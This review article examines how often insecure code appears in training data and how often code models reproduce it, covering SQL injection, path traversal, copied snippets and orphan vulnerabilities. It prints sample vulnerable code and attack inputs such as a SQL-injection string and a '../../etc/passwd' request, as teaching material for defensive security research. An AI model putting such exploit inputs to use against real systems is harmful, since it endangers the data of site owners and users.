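# How Often Flawed Code Appears in Training Data and How Often Models Reproduce It

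## Insecure coding habits and how code models learn them

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs, either by continuing code that a programmer has begun or by following a request in ordinary English. Such models learn mostly from code published on sites such as GitHub. Some of that code has bugs or security holes, and the models often write insecure code too. They may reproduce flaws about as often as those flaws occur in the training data, but testing this means comparing the two rates, which requires a few ideas from programming and machine learning.

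### An insecure idiom and its secure form

Suppose a website looks up a user by the name that a visitor types into a form. Python programmers write this in two common ways:

```python
# insecure: the input becomes part of the command
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")

# secure: the input travels separately, as a value
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
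```

For a name like Alice, both lines return the same row. But the first line pastes the visitor's input into the text of the command. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true of every row, so the query returns the whole table. With other inputs, an attacker may be able to read other tables, log in without a password or, on some set-ups, delete data. In the second line, the question mark is a placeholder. The command's meaning is fixed before the input arrives, so the database searches for a person whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1`.

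Security engineers call this attack SQL injection, after the language of database queries. The first line is an insecure idiom: a common way of writing some piece of code that leaves it open to attack. It passes ordinary tests, which helps to explain how it survives. (A user called O'Brien would break it, but few test suites contain an O'Brien.)

MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public numbered list of such weaknesses called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). SQL injection is CWE-89. Log injection, CWE-117, happens when a program writes a visitor's text into its log without removing line breaks, which lets the visitor forge log entries. To find weaknesses in bulk, researchers mostly use static analysers such as Semgrep, Bandit and CodeQL, which look for flaws in code without running it. Dynamic tests instead run the code on a hostile input and check what happens.

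### How training turns code into habits

A model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, runs the model over a huge amount of text and code and adjusts its internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. To write a program, the software around the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Neither pretraining nor this generation process explicitly takes security into account. If `cursor.execute(` is followed by a formatted string in some training files and a placeholder in others, the model learns to give some probability to each.

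*Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes two public datasets that contain large amounts of code. The first version of The Stack holds six terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages. The Pile is mostly English text but includes 95 gigabytes from GitHub and 32 from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer forums. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. OpenAI made Codex, the model behind the first version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, by fine-tuning a version of GPT-3 on 159 gigabytes of Python. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards programs that do well by some measure, often passing tests.

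How often the model writes insecure code also depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the software samples from the learned probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, it picks the most likely token more and more often. If the choice between the two database lines depends on one token, and the insecure option has a probability of 40%, the model writes the insecure line in about four out of ten attempts at temperature 1 and almost never near 0.

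The frequency of a flaw in training data can be measured as a count, an overall share, or a conditional share. Suppose a corpus has a million files, of which 1,000 look up a user in a database, and 400 of those paste the input directly into the query. The count of flawed examples is 400. The overall share, the fraction of all training examples that have this flaw, is 0.04%. The conditional share, the fraction among examples that do the same task in a similar context, is 40%. Because a model predicts the next token from the context, the conditional share is the natural one to expect its output to follow.

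### Copies, idioms and independent mistakes

An insecure line can get into a model's output by at least three routes, and it may look the same whichever route it took.

Models sometimes reproduce training code word for word, including its flaws. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents (models that read files, run commands and edit code on their own) rewrite missing parts of software projects whose original code had a known vulnerability. Security experts then reviewed 120 failed attempts, 20 for each model. They found that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's original implementation from memory, including the vulnerability, and that Claude Fable 5 had the most verbatim copies of the six. The experts saw only the output, not any training data, so "from memory" is an inference, though a reasonable one for public projects.

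Perhaps more often, a model writes new code but repeats an insecure habit from existing code. In the same benchmark, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a 207-line Java class that imports settings from an uploaded file. Its version read the file with `new Yaml().load(text)`, the default call of a popular library, which lets an attacker use a malicious file to create arbitrary objects on the server. The class passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Two of the other models used the library's safe constructor instead and passed every test. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in log-writing code. Models from different companies kept producing lines such as `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"` without removing line breaks from the message. The models need not have copied such lines from any particular file.

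A model can also simply make a mistake. On the same Java task as Kimi-K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called `nextEntry()`, a method the class does not have. The correct name is `getNextEntry()`. The model seems to have invented the name, but it may have mixed Java with Kotlin, a closely related language that allows nearly the same spelling.

Reproduction means that the model writes a flaw from its training data, either by copying code or by reusing an idiom. An independent mistake does not count. Deleting a flawed file should stop the model from copying that file, but it will do little about an idiom that thousands of other files share, and nothing about an independent mistake. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the code's exposure, that is, whether and how often it appeared in the training data. In one of the tasks that Wu and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6-Sol took the first item of a list without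 checking that the list had any items, and the program crashed on malformed image files. The vulnerable original has the same missing check, but forgetting to check for an empty list is also among the most ordinary mistakes in programming, so the model may have made the mistake independently.

### How often models write insecure code

Pearce and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Ji and colleagues, judged about 40% of 1,689 programs from GitHub Copilot vulnerable. A larger study, *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025), found a somewhat lower rate. It gave five models that anyone can download 1,404 requests in eight programming languages and checked the results with a static analyser. Between a quarter and a third of the programs were insecure at the first attempt. The models wrote secure code 78 to 88% of the time in Python but only 59 to 67% of the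 time in C. Reflexion returns the analyser's findings to the model and has it try again. Three rounds of this raised the average share of secure programs from 71% to 79%.

Those models are small by current standards. Santos de Moura and colleagues probably have the best series of measurements for newer ones. They tested 32 models from seven companies, covering three successive releases from each, and had every model write 100 programs for each of 119 short tasks. They ran every program against both ordinary and hostile inputs. Among the newest flagship models, the share of first attempts that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In every family, the newest flagship wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest did.

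Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has repeated its own test since July 2025. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced the test's first meaningful gain, an average pass rate of 62%, which leaves 38% of tasks with a flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored highest, at 73%. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Vonk (2026) could not reproduce the 62% average, because the pass rates for the test's four kinds of weakness average about 50%. Vonk also noted that the October round covered 18 models, while July's covered 11. The top score of 73% is only slightly higher than the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025.

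Wu and colleagues reported the worst figures, for agents that had to write much more code, ranging from single functions to whole source trees. Between 74 and 91% of the agents' solutions worked, but only 16 to 25% also passed the security tests. Roughly three-quarters of the working solutions were therefore still vulnerable.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Tippe found at least one detectable weakness in about 12% of 7,703 public GitHub files that their programmers had attributed to AI tools.

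### Why the figures disagree

These numbers range from about 12% to about 75%. Differences between the models explain only a little of this spread, and much of it comes from the choice of tasks. Most files on GitHub do nothing dangerous. A file that sorts a list, for example, offers few chances to introduce a SQL injection vulnerability. Test designers pick tasks where a security mistake is possible, and Wu and colleagues went further by choosing the hardest vulnerabilities from their pool.

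Results for SQL injection differ widely between tests. Vonk reports that models avoided it in 83.7% of tasks in Veracode's October test, while agents tested by Wu and colleagues produced working code free of it in 19.4% of attempts. Both figures are for the same CWE entry, but the test methods differ. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) describes Veracode's tasks as completing a block of code, which a static analyser then checks. Wu and colleagues used eight real vulnerabilities and attacked the running program.

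An average over a few kinds of weakness also depends heavily on which ones the test includes. Veracode's pass rate for log injection, for example, was 12.6%. The wording of the requests can also change the result. Datta and colleagues report that Hariharan and colleagues raised the share of secure answers on an older benchmark by 10 points by removing requests that could hardly be answered securely, and by 18 points by removing names and comments that hinted at the flaw.

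The measured rate of insecure code also depends on how the code is checked. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe a test of GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of the samples, while people reading the same samples found it in 74%. Comparing a rate of insecure output with a rate of insecure training code therefore means little unless the same detector produced both rates and both cover the same kind of task.

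### The argument from frequency

The usual case for cleaning up training data runs something like this, although its proponents rarely spell it out:

1. Flawed idioms are common in the training data where they matter, among examples that do the same job in a similar context.
2. A model's output follows their frequency.
3. No other cause of insecure output dominates.
4. Changing the data changes the output, at little cost to the model's skill at programming.

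The first two premises make up the diagnosis, but people assert them much more often than they measure them. Datta and colleagues say in their introduction that vulnerabilities can carry over from training code into generated code, but they measure only the generated code. Vonk explains a small improvement on cross-site scripting (letting a visitor's text run as code in a web page) by saying that a model trained on enough recent code produces safe code more often. Vonk may be right, but gives no count of safe and unsafe examples in any training data. Such counts are hard to make because companies seldom publish what they train on. In 2024, Ji and colleagues called transparency too poor even to settle whether better models write more insecure code.

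In Veracode's test, models avoid SQL injection most of the time but almost never avoid log injection. Frequency in the training data could explain the difference, since placeholders are widespread in published code while hardly anyone strips line breaks from log messages. Vonk reports that Veracode has a different explanation, which is that avoiding log injection requires following a piece of input through the whole application, and models are bad at that. The results of Santos de Moura and colleagues are evidence against this explanation, at least as a complete one, because their tasks consist of a single function where the fix is one extra step, and nearly all models still fail. Frequency therefore seems the better guess, but it is still a guess because neither group counted how often the training code includes that step.

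The third premise concerns factors other than frequency, and there is already some reason to doubt it. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task asking for secure code, three of four models gained 15 to 21 percentage points. Those models must already have been able to write the secure form, so what they write by default depends on the request as well as on what they learned.

The fourth premise is that cleaning up the training data would remedy the problem. Testing it requires changing the data, retraining the model, and measuring both the flaws in its code and its programming skill. Skill is usually measured as pass@1, the fraction of problems that a model solves on its first attempt, as judged by tests. The remedy could work even if the diagnosis is wrong, because fine-tuning on secure examples might teach a model to write placeholders whatever had caused it to do otherwise.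 A successful clean-up is therefore weak evidence that the frequency of flaws in the training data was the cause, and the first two premises need their own measurements.

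## How flawed snippets spread by copying

Programmers copy a lot of code from forums, tutorials and each other's projects. When the copied code has a flaw, every copy adds one to the flaw's count in a training corpus, even though only one person made the mistake. To measure how much flawed code comes from copying, researchers need to recognise copies, including edited ones.

### Four types of clone and how to find them

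A clone is a piece of code that is the same as another or closely similar to it, usually because somebody copied it. Researchers distinguish four types. Suppose that a website lets visitors read files from a folder called `uploads`, and that a programmer has written the function `load`:

```python
# the original
def load(name):
    path = "uploads/" + name
    return open(path).read()

# type 2: renamed
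def fetch(item):
    p = "uploads/" + item
    return open(p).read()

# type 3: edited
def fetch(item):
    print("reading", item)
    p = "uploads/" + item
    return open(p).read()

# type 4: the same function in different code
def fetch(item):
    return Path("uploads", item).read_text()
```

A type 1 clone is identical to the original except for spacing and comments, so it has the same flaws. For example, the original might let visitors request files from a folder called `uploads` without checking the file path. In a path, `..` stands for the folder above, so a visitor who asks for `../settings.py` gets a file from outside `uploads`.

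Comparing hashes is the least computationally demanding way to find copies. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) used hashes to search World of Code, a research archive of nearly all public source code. About 2.2 billion file versions, or 7.4% of those in the archive, appeared in more than one project. But changing a single space changes the hash, so the method misses most edited copies, and it cannot find a function pasted into a larger file. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024), which also relied on exact matches, notes that the real extent of copying may be higher for this reason.

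Token-based detectors discard comments and spacing, split each function into tokens (`open`, `(`, `path` and so on) and compare these. Some first replace every variable name with the same placeholder, which makes a type 2 clone identical to the original. SourcererCC, a widely used detector, counts the tokens two functions share, regardless of order, and reports a clone if the overlap reaches a threshold, often 80%. This catches copies with a few added or deleted lines, but heavily edited copies fall below the threshold.

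Tree-based detectors parse the code into a syntax tree. For `load`, the tree has a function at the top, an assignment and a return statement below it, and an addition below the assignment. DECKARD, for example, counts the nodes of each kind in every part of a tree and reports parts with similar counts as clones. Names and layout matter little, so renaming does not hide a copy. But the code has to parse, and many forum snippets are fragments. Unrelated short functions also often have the same shape, which causes false alarms.

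Neither kind of detector reliably finds type 4 clones, because they share few tokens and differ in structure. Recognising them requires working out what the code does, which no program can do in every case.

Clone detectors also disagree. In *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (2018) tried seven of them on 72,365 Java snippets from Stack Overflow. One detector, NiCad, failed to parse 44,960 of the snippets. The researchers chose two, SourcererCC and Simian, to look for clones between the snippets and a set of open-source projects. SourcererCC reported 1,678 pairs and Simian 721, but only 110 pairs were on both lists, mainly because SourcererCC compares whole functions while Simian compares any run of lines.

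Similar code is not always copied. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues read all 2,289 pairs on the merged list and judged 226 to be false alarms and 1,495 to be boilerplate, such as the `equals` methods that Java programmers write in much the same way every time. Even an exact match does not prove copying. He and colleagues attributed 28.9% of the 690,500 apparent copying events in their sample to coincidence or to tool-generated files.

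Flawed copies are also hard to count because a fix can be tiny. Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, had a function called `compare` that kept memory in use for longer than necessary. Its developers fixed this in 2014 by adding one line. A clone detector with an 80% threshold can easily match both the old and the new version, so somebody still has to check each copy for the missing line to find out how many are flawed.

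### Between Stack Overflow and software projects

*An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) summarises an earlier study of Android apps by Fischer and colleagues (2017). Fischer's team collected security-related snippets from Stack Overflow, labelled some by hand as secure or insecure, and trained a classifier to label the rest. They then searched 1.3 million apps for clones of the snippets. They found that 15.4% of the apps contained code from Stack Overflow, and that 97.9% of the code they analysed had at least one insecure block. The 97.9% figure covers only security-related code, not Stack Overflow as a whole.

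Verdi and colleagues did a similar study of C++ but used human reviewers. They started with answers whose web address appears in a file on GitHub, as when a programmer copies code and credits the source in a comment. The answers contained 72,483 C++ snippets, counting edited versions, and grouping identical ones left 2,056 to read. Three reviewers first marked 498 as possibly vulnerable. After a second reading and group votes, 99 remained, in 69 answers. The snippets were hard to judge, and the reviewers' agreement before discussion was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

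One of the 69 answers, with a score of 263 and more than 174,000 views, shows how to generate a random string. The code should pick from 62 letters and digits, but it also includes the character that marks the end of a string, so it occasionally puts an end marker in the middle of the result. A program that used this code for passwords would sometimes produce very short ones.

Links to the 69 answers appear in 2,859 GitHub files. A link does not show that the file contains the flaw, since the programmer may have copied another part of the answer, used a corrected version or taken only the idea. Verdi and colleagues therefore chose a few strings for each snippet and checked whether they appeared in a certain order in the linked files. They judged that 287 files, about a tenth, contained the flaw. When they checked 296 files by hand, the method was right for 78.72% of them. In their abstract,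 they describe the 2,859 files as projects that reused the vulnerable snippets, about ten times as many as they judged to contain the flaw.

The figure of 287 files, though, probably underestimates all copying from these answers, because the search covered only files with a link. In a survey that Verdi and colleagues cite, about half of the respondents had copied code without credit. By the time of the study, programmers had fixed the flaw in 34 of the 287 files. The team reported the problem to 174 projects and received 15 replies, only two of them from owners who said they had made the fix.

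People also copy code in the other direction, from projects to Stack Overflow. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues took snippets of at least ten lines from accepted answers, which are those the asker marked as solving the problem. They compared these with 2013 versions of 111 Java projects, more than two years older than their copy of Stack Overflow, to allow time for copying. Two people read every matching pair and found evidence that 153 snippets had been copied from projects, such as a remark in the answer saying where the code came from. Only one snippet had clearly been copied from Stack Overflow into a project, but the choice of old projects made such a low count almost inevitable.

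Of the 153 snippets, 100 no longer matched the current version of the original. Most lacked a later improvement, and ten lacked a bug fix. One of the ten was `humanReadableInt`, a Hadoop function that turns a file size into readable text. It has a race condition, so it can go wrong when two parts of a program call it at the same time. Hadoop's developers had replaced it in 2013. The researchers found the old version in two popular projects, deeplearning4j and Apache Hive, though they could not tell whether it had come from Stack Overflow or directly from Hadoop. In May 2018, 99 of the 100 outdated answers were still marked as accepted, and only six had a comment pointing out a problem.

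However, the researchers found only 47 exact copies of the outdated snippets in 130,719 GitHub projects, 12 of them buggy. They concluded that outdated answers do little harm, which seems right for Java snippets of this kind.

### Orphan vulnerabilities

Copying whole files appears to spread flaws much further. Many projects include a library's source files directly instead of getting the library through a package manager, which would record its name and version. If the library's developers later fix a flaw, the copies still contain it. *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2022) calls a flaw that survives this way an orphan vulnerability.

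In 2021, the team built a tool that takes the change that fixed a flaw in the original and lists the earlier, vulnerable versions of the file. The tool then uses hashes to find every project in World of Code that has ever contained one of those versions, and checks what each project contains now. The table gives the results for three flaws: one in libpng, a library that reads images, and two in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

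| Flaw | Fixed in the original | Projects still vulnerable | Projects with a known fixed version | File changed, status unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libpng, reading images | August 2017 | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 |
| OpenSSL, "Heartbleed" | April 2014 | 121 | 3,156 | 211 |
| OpenSSL, server crash | March 2021 | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 |

Heartbleed let attackers read secret data from servers and made headlines around the world, which probably explains why so few vulnerable copies were left. Of the 121 remaining, 113 belonged to projects with no activity since before the fix. The libpng flaw was officially rated "critical", yet most copies still had it more than three years after the fix. The figure of 458 understates the repairs, though. Reid and colleagues opened ten of the files with unknown status, and eight no longer had the flaw. If the other files are like those ten, about 16,000 projects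 had fixed it, still only a quarter of the number that had not.

Few projects fixed the flaw when offered a patch. The researchers sent one to 82 active projects with the libpng flaw and waited up to two weeks. Seven accepted it and one moved to a newer version of the library. Two said they would keep the vulnerable code, and the rest did not answer.

Flaws can also spread through forks, which are copies of entire projects that then develop separately. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) explains that if somebody forks a project after a flaw has entered it and before the fix, the fork will most likely stay vulnerable until somebody merges the fix into it.

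He and colleagues have the most recent figures, which also cover many more flaws. They searched World of Code for vulnerable file versions from a dataset of 15,732 publicly listed vulnerabilities, and found 17,314 commits (recorded changes to a project) that had copied one of these versions. In 88% of these commits, the programmer had copied a third-party library into the project. Where the researchers could observe both the original fix and a later change that removed the flaw from the copy, the median delay between the two was 640 days. This leaves out copies that nobody repaired, so the typical flaw probably survives longer.

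One reason for the delay is that programmers seldom note where a file came from. In the wider sample of copying events, only 4.3% had a traceable record of the source. Without that record, the owner of a copy is unlikely to hear about a fix. Researchers have also found such copies in The Stack v2, a large public corpus of code used as training data.

### What copying does to frequency

In the earlier example corpus, 400 of the 1,000 files that look up a user have the SQL injection flaw. If 300 other projects copy the same one of those 400 files, the number of flawed examples rises from 400 to 700 and the conditional share rises from 40% to 54%, though no one has made a new mistake. One programmer's mistake now accounts for 301 of the 700 flawed examples.

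If another 300 projects copy one of the secure files, the conditional share drops back to 44%, while the count stays at 700. Copying flawed code therefore always raises a flaw's count, but it raises the conditional share only if people copy flawed code more readily than secure code for the same task. There is some reason to think they do, at least for a while, because when somebody discovers a flaw in a library, every existing copy has it and nobody has copied the secure version yet.

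Reid and colleagues found 63,441 projects with vulnerable copies of libpng and 458 known to be fixed. The share of all libpng copies that are vulnerable must be lower than in this sample, perhaps much lower, because they searched only for projects that had at some point contained a vulnerable version. This left out every project that first copied libpng after the fix.

The effect on a model also depends on how its developers count copies. When Reid and colleagues grouped related forks together, the number of projects with the newer OpenSSL flaw fell from 1,614 to 132. They found 951 potentially vulnerable versions of the libpng file, so removing exact duplicates, a common step in preparing training data, would reduce the 63,441 copies across projects to at most 951, a factor of more than 60. A mistake that looks widespread on GitHub may therefore be fairly rare in a model's training data.

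### A flawed file server, from 2010 to the chatbots

The flaw in the `uploads` example has a real counterpart, which Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, followed from an old post on GitHub to the answers of chatbots. It occurs in a short recipe for Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The recipe sets up a simple file server, which sends visitors the files in a public folder. Its core looks like this:

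```javascript
const wanted = url.parse(req.url).pathname;     // what the visitor asks for
const file = path.join(process.cwd(), wanted);  // folder + request
res.end(fs.readFileSync(file));                 // send that file
```

If the public folder is `/home/myapp/`, a request for `../../etc/passwd` leads to `/etc/passwd`, which lists the server's user accounts. Other requests can reveal passwords and keys in the program's settings. This weakness is called path traversal, or CWE-22.

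The oldest copy the team found is a Gist from 2010, a short piece of code shared on GitHub. A commenter warned in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. In 2014 somebody repeated the warning, and somebody else tested the code and declared it safe. Much the same exchange took place in 2018. Akhoundali and colleagues convincingly attribute this to the way programmers test servers. They usually use a web browser or `curl`, a command-line tool, and both remove the `..` from an address before sending it. The attack never reaches the server, so the code appears safe. An attacker uses a tool that leaves the address unchanged.

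Meanwhile, a version of the recipe appeared in Mozilla's documentation for web developers in 2015 and stayed vulnerable until 2022. Another appeared in late 2015 on a Stack Overflow page that people have since viewed more than 758,000 times. On a second Stack Overflow page, a programmer suspected the flaw but could not confirm it, and the code stayed up. Several Node.js courses also taught the recipe.

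To find out how many projects had copied the recipe, the team searched GitHub for files containing its typical keywords and found 41,870 files from 40,546 projects. The static analyser Semgrep marked 8,397 of the files as vulnerable. The team then started each of these programs in an isolated environment, placed a file outside the public folder and tried to read it through the server. They succeeded with 1,756 projects.

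The real number of vulnerable programs is certainly higher. Almost half of the marked programs, 3,908, did not start automatically. When the team started 30 of the most popular ones by hand, nine were vulnerable. The team also left out forks, and the most popular project in its data has more than 5,200.

The team sent full details and a patch to 464 projects, but only 63 of them, or 14%, removed the flaw. The rate was 42% among 31 very popular projects that the team contacted privately, and about 11% among the rest. Some owners mistook the report for spam, and others replied that they used the server only for testing or no longer maintained the project.

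Finally, Akhoundali and colleagues tested whether chatbots write the same flaw. They asked each chatbot ten times for a simple file server that used no third-party libraries, then attacked the resulting programs. Of the 80 programs, 76 were vulnerable. They then asked the chatbots, in the same conversations, to make the code secure, and 42 of the 80 new versions were still vulnerable. In a separate run, they asked for a secure file server from the start, and 56 of 80 were vulnerable. GPT-3.5 and one mode of Microsoft's Copilot produced no secure programs in any of the three conditions.

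The team concludes that the recipe has contaminated the chatbots. This is plausible, but the test cannot establish it. A model could make the same mistake without having seen this recipe, much as a beginner would, because joining the folder to the visitor's request is the obvious way to write a file server. The chatbots are also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and newer models generally write safer code, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

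The GitHub search gives a rough idea of the conditional share, which does not match the chatbots' output well. Semgrep marked 20% of the files with the right keywords as vulnerable, and the team managed to attack 4%, whereas 95% of the chatbots' first answers were vulnerable. Perhaps most of the other files use the same functions for something else and do not belong in the comparison. The forum pages and courses may also have had more influence in training than the projects did, or the chatbots may produce the most common form for this exact request more often than it appears in their training data. Nobody has counted the recipe and its secure alternatives in that data, which would be necessary to decide between these explanations.

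## Measuring how common flawed code is in a training corpus

To learn how common a flawed way of coding a task is compared with the alternatives, researchers have to find both the flawed code and the alternatives in the training data. Most audits look only for the flawed code and divide the amount by the size of the whole corpus. The result is easy to obtain, but it is a poor predictor of what a model will write when asked for a particular piece of code.

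### Three measures of prevalence

The count, the overall share and the conditional share (the share among examples of the same task) can give very different impressions of the same corpus. Here is an invented one of a million functions:

| Task | Functions | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpack an uploaded archive | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Look up a record in a database | 40,000 | 4,000 | 10% |
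| Everything else | 959,000 | 45,200 | 4.7% |
| Whole corpus | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% |

The flaw in the first row is related to the one in the file server. An archive can contain a file named `../settings.py`, and a program that doesn't check the path will unpack it outside the intended folder.

The training data contains five times as many flawed database lookups as flawed archive functions, but a model that writes each form as often as it occurs there would get the archive task wrong eight times in ten and the database task once in ten. The overall share of flawed code, 5%, matches neither error rate, and it also depends on code unrelated to either task. Adding a million flawless sorting functions would halve it and leave both conditional shares unchanged. Deleting half of the flawed archive functions would lower the conditional share for archives from 80% to 67%, but the overall share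 only from 5% to 4.96%.

A simple sum connects the measures. Let *c* be the conditional share for a task, *p* the task's share of the corpus, and *q* its share of the requests that the model receives. If the model follows the conditional shares exactly, then:

```
flawed share of the corpus = sum of p × c over all tasks
flawed share of the output = sum of q × c over all tasks
```

The two results are equal when people request tasks in the same proportions as they appear in the corpus. This is roughly true when researchers hold out some functions from the corpus and ask the model to write them, but far from true in a security benchmark, whose designers pick dangerous tasks. If half of the requests concerned archives and half concerned databases, the model would write flawed code 45% of the time, even though its training corpus is only 5% flawed.

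Published audits mostly report the overall share of flawed code. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found quality problems in 4.98% of the Python functions they took from The Stack, and *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) reports that about 6% of another Python dataset is insecure. Readers can't work out from these figures how often to expect a model to make a particular mistake, such as mishandling an archive.

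A conditional share takes more work and judgement because the auditor has to decide what counts as the same task. For example, Python code that picks a random number might choose a quiz question or create a password-reset link. The standard `random` module is fine for the quiz but unsafe for the link, since an attacker may be able to predict its output. If the auditor groups both uses together, the resulting share is accurate for neither use, but very narrow groups soon contain too few examples to count.

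### Why static analysers disagree

A static analyser has a list of rules, each describing a pattern in code, and reports every place where a rule matches. The share of code it flags therefore depends heavily on which patterns its developers chose to write rules for.

In *An Empirical Study of Code Smells in Transformer-based Code Generation Techniques*, Siddiq, Majumder and colleagues (2022) ran two analysers, Pylint and Bandit, on each of three sets of Python training code. Pylint checks mainly for poor style and likely bugs, and Bandit checks only for security problems. APPS contains solutions to programming exercises, CodeXGlue contains single functions from GitHub, and Code Clippy contains whole files.

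| Dataset | Samples | Flagged by Pylint | Flagged by Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 117,232 | 69% | 2% |
| Code Clippy | 139,655 | 39% | 10% |
| CodeXGlue | 251,820 | 97% | 5% |

Pylint and Bandit rank the datasets differently. Code Clippy has the smallest flagged share according to Pylint and the largest according to Bandit. Yet most findings were correct by each tool's own standards. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with all 384 of Pylint's findings and 345 of Bandit's 380.

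Formatting accounts for much of Pylint's high figures. With the three datasets weighted equally, two rules, against irregular indentation and over-long lines, produced about 35% of its messages. Another 26% reported undefined variables, and many of these probably result from cutting functions out of their files to build datasets. This removes the imports at the top of the file, so Pylint can't resolve some names, even though the function may have worked in its original project.

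Pylint's settings also affect the results, and the same program can flag nearly everything or much less depending on what a study is looking for. Siddiq and colleagues had already switched off its messages about missing documentation, stray spaces and imports. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (2026), a study of data-science notebooks, kept many of these rules. Pylint reported that 99.39% of the notebooks had no description at the top and 98.29% had over-long lines. *Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics* (2026) looked for code that works incorrectly, so it dropped the messages about style, documentation and imports.

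Most of Bandit's findings in the two GitHub datasets come from a single rule, so its percentages are a weaker measure of insecurity than they appear. The rule flags `assert`, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false, because Python can run with these checks switched off. It produced 75% of the findings in Code Clippy and 56% of those in CodeXGlue. Programmers use `assert` constantly in tests, where it does no harm, so *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) excluded test files from its Bandit scan.

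Bandit also failed to parse 53% of the Code Clippy files. Siddiq and colleagues noticed that such files had names ending in `.py` but contained notebooks or documentation. Without the unparsed files, the flagged share of Code Clippy would be about 22% instead of 10%.

Improta and colleagues used Semgrep. Before scanning, they removed test functions and reformatted all the code with an automatic tool, which prevented warnings about indentation and long lines. They attribute the gap between their 4.98% and Pylint's 39% to 97% to these formatting rules. That explanation is convincing but incomplete, because the undefined variables must also have contributed. Only a fifth of the functions Semgrep flagged, or about 1% of all functions, had a security problem.

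Similar tools give similar results on similar data. The 6% in *Taught by the Flawed* comes from running Bandit on Python functions from CodeSearchNet, the source of CodeXGlue's functions, and is close to the 5% that Siddiq and colleagues found. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) used a third tool, SonarQube, on CodeSearchNet's Python code and found different kinds of problems. The ten most common issues it reported included commented-out code and code that never runs.

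*How Well Do SAST Tools Work Across Languages?* (2026) compares several analysers on programs that implement a protocol for charging electric cars. SonarQube reported 3,428 findings and Semgrep 160, probably in large part because SonarQube has so many rules about general code quality. For security problems in Python, however, SonarQube reported 34 findings and Bandit 641. Security tools can also differ in which programs they flag. In *SecDrift* (2026), Bandit flagged 515 AI-written programs, and Semgrep flagged 363 of these and no others.

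Estimates also depend on the unit that researchers count. Suppose that 5% of functions have a flaw, independently of each other, and that every file has ten functions. About 40% of files would then contain at least one flawed function, so an audit of files would report a rate about eight times as high as an audit of functions from the same projects.

Analysers normally count only flawed examples. To get the conditional share for SQL injection, a researcher would need one rule to count `execute` calls that paste a visitor's input into the query and another to count calls that use a placeholder, and would then divide the first count by the sum of both.

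### Flaws that somebody later fixed

Version histories offer evidence of flawed code that does not depend on an analyser's rules. If a programmer changed a file to fix a bug, the earlier version presumably had the bug. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) applied this idea to The Stack v2, the training corpus in which researchers had found copies of vulnerable library files. Jahanshahi and Mockus had also worked on the orphan vulnerabilities study.

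Suppose that the corpus contains a file with the function `load` from the previous section. Git, the program that most projects use to record changes, computes a hash for every version of a file, and The Stack v2 lists these hashes. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up each hash in World of Code, which records the old and new versions of the files changed in each commit. If a commit in any public project replaced this version of the file, the search returns the new version and the programmer's message, which might be "Fix path traversal". The commit can come from a different project than the training file did, so a fix in one project reveals the flaw in every identical copy.

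The researchers counted a commit as a fix if its message contained *CVE* or any of the words *fix*, *bug*, *issue*, *patch*, *error*, *resolve*, *correct*, *problem*, *debug* and some of their variants. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list of specific vulnerabilities in particular products, whereas the CWE lists types of weakness. The researchers searched both the full corpus and a cleaned set, from which the corpus's developers had removed near-duplicates and other files that failed their filters. For most of the figures, they used random samples of one in 128.

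| | Full corpus | Cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct file versions | 583 million | 87 million |
| Have a newer version | 17.30% | 10.18% |
| Of the updated files, changed by a fix | 17.31% | 14.36% |
| First versions that nobody ever changed | 58% | 53% |

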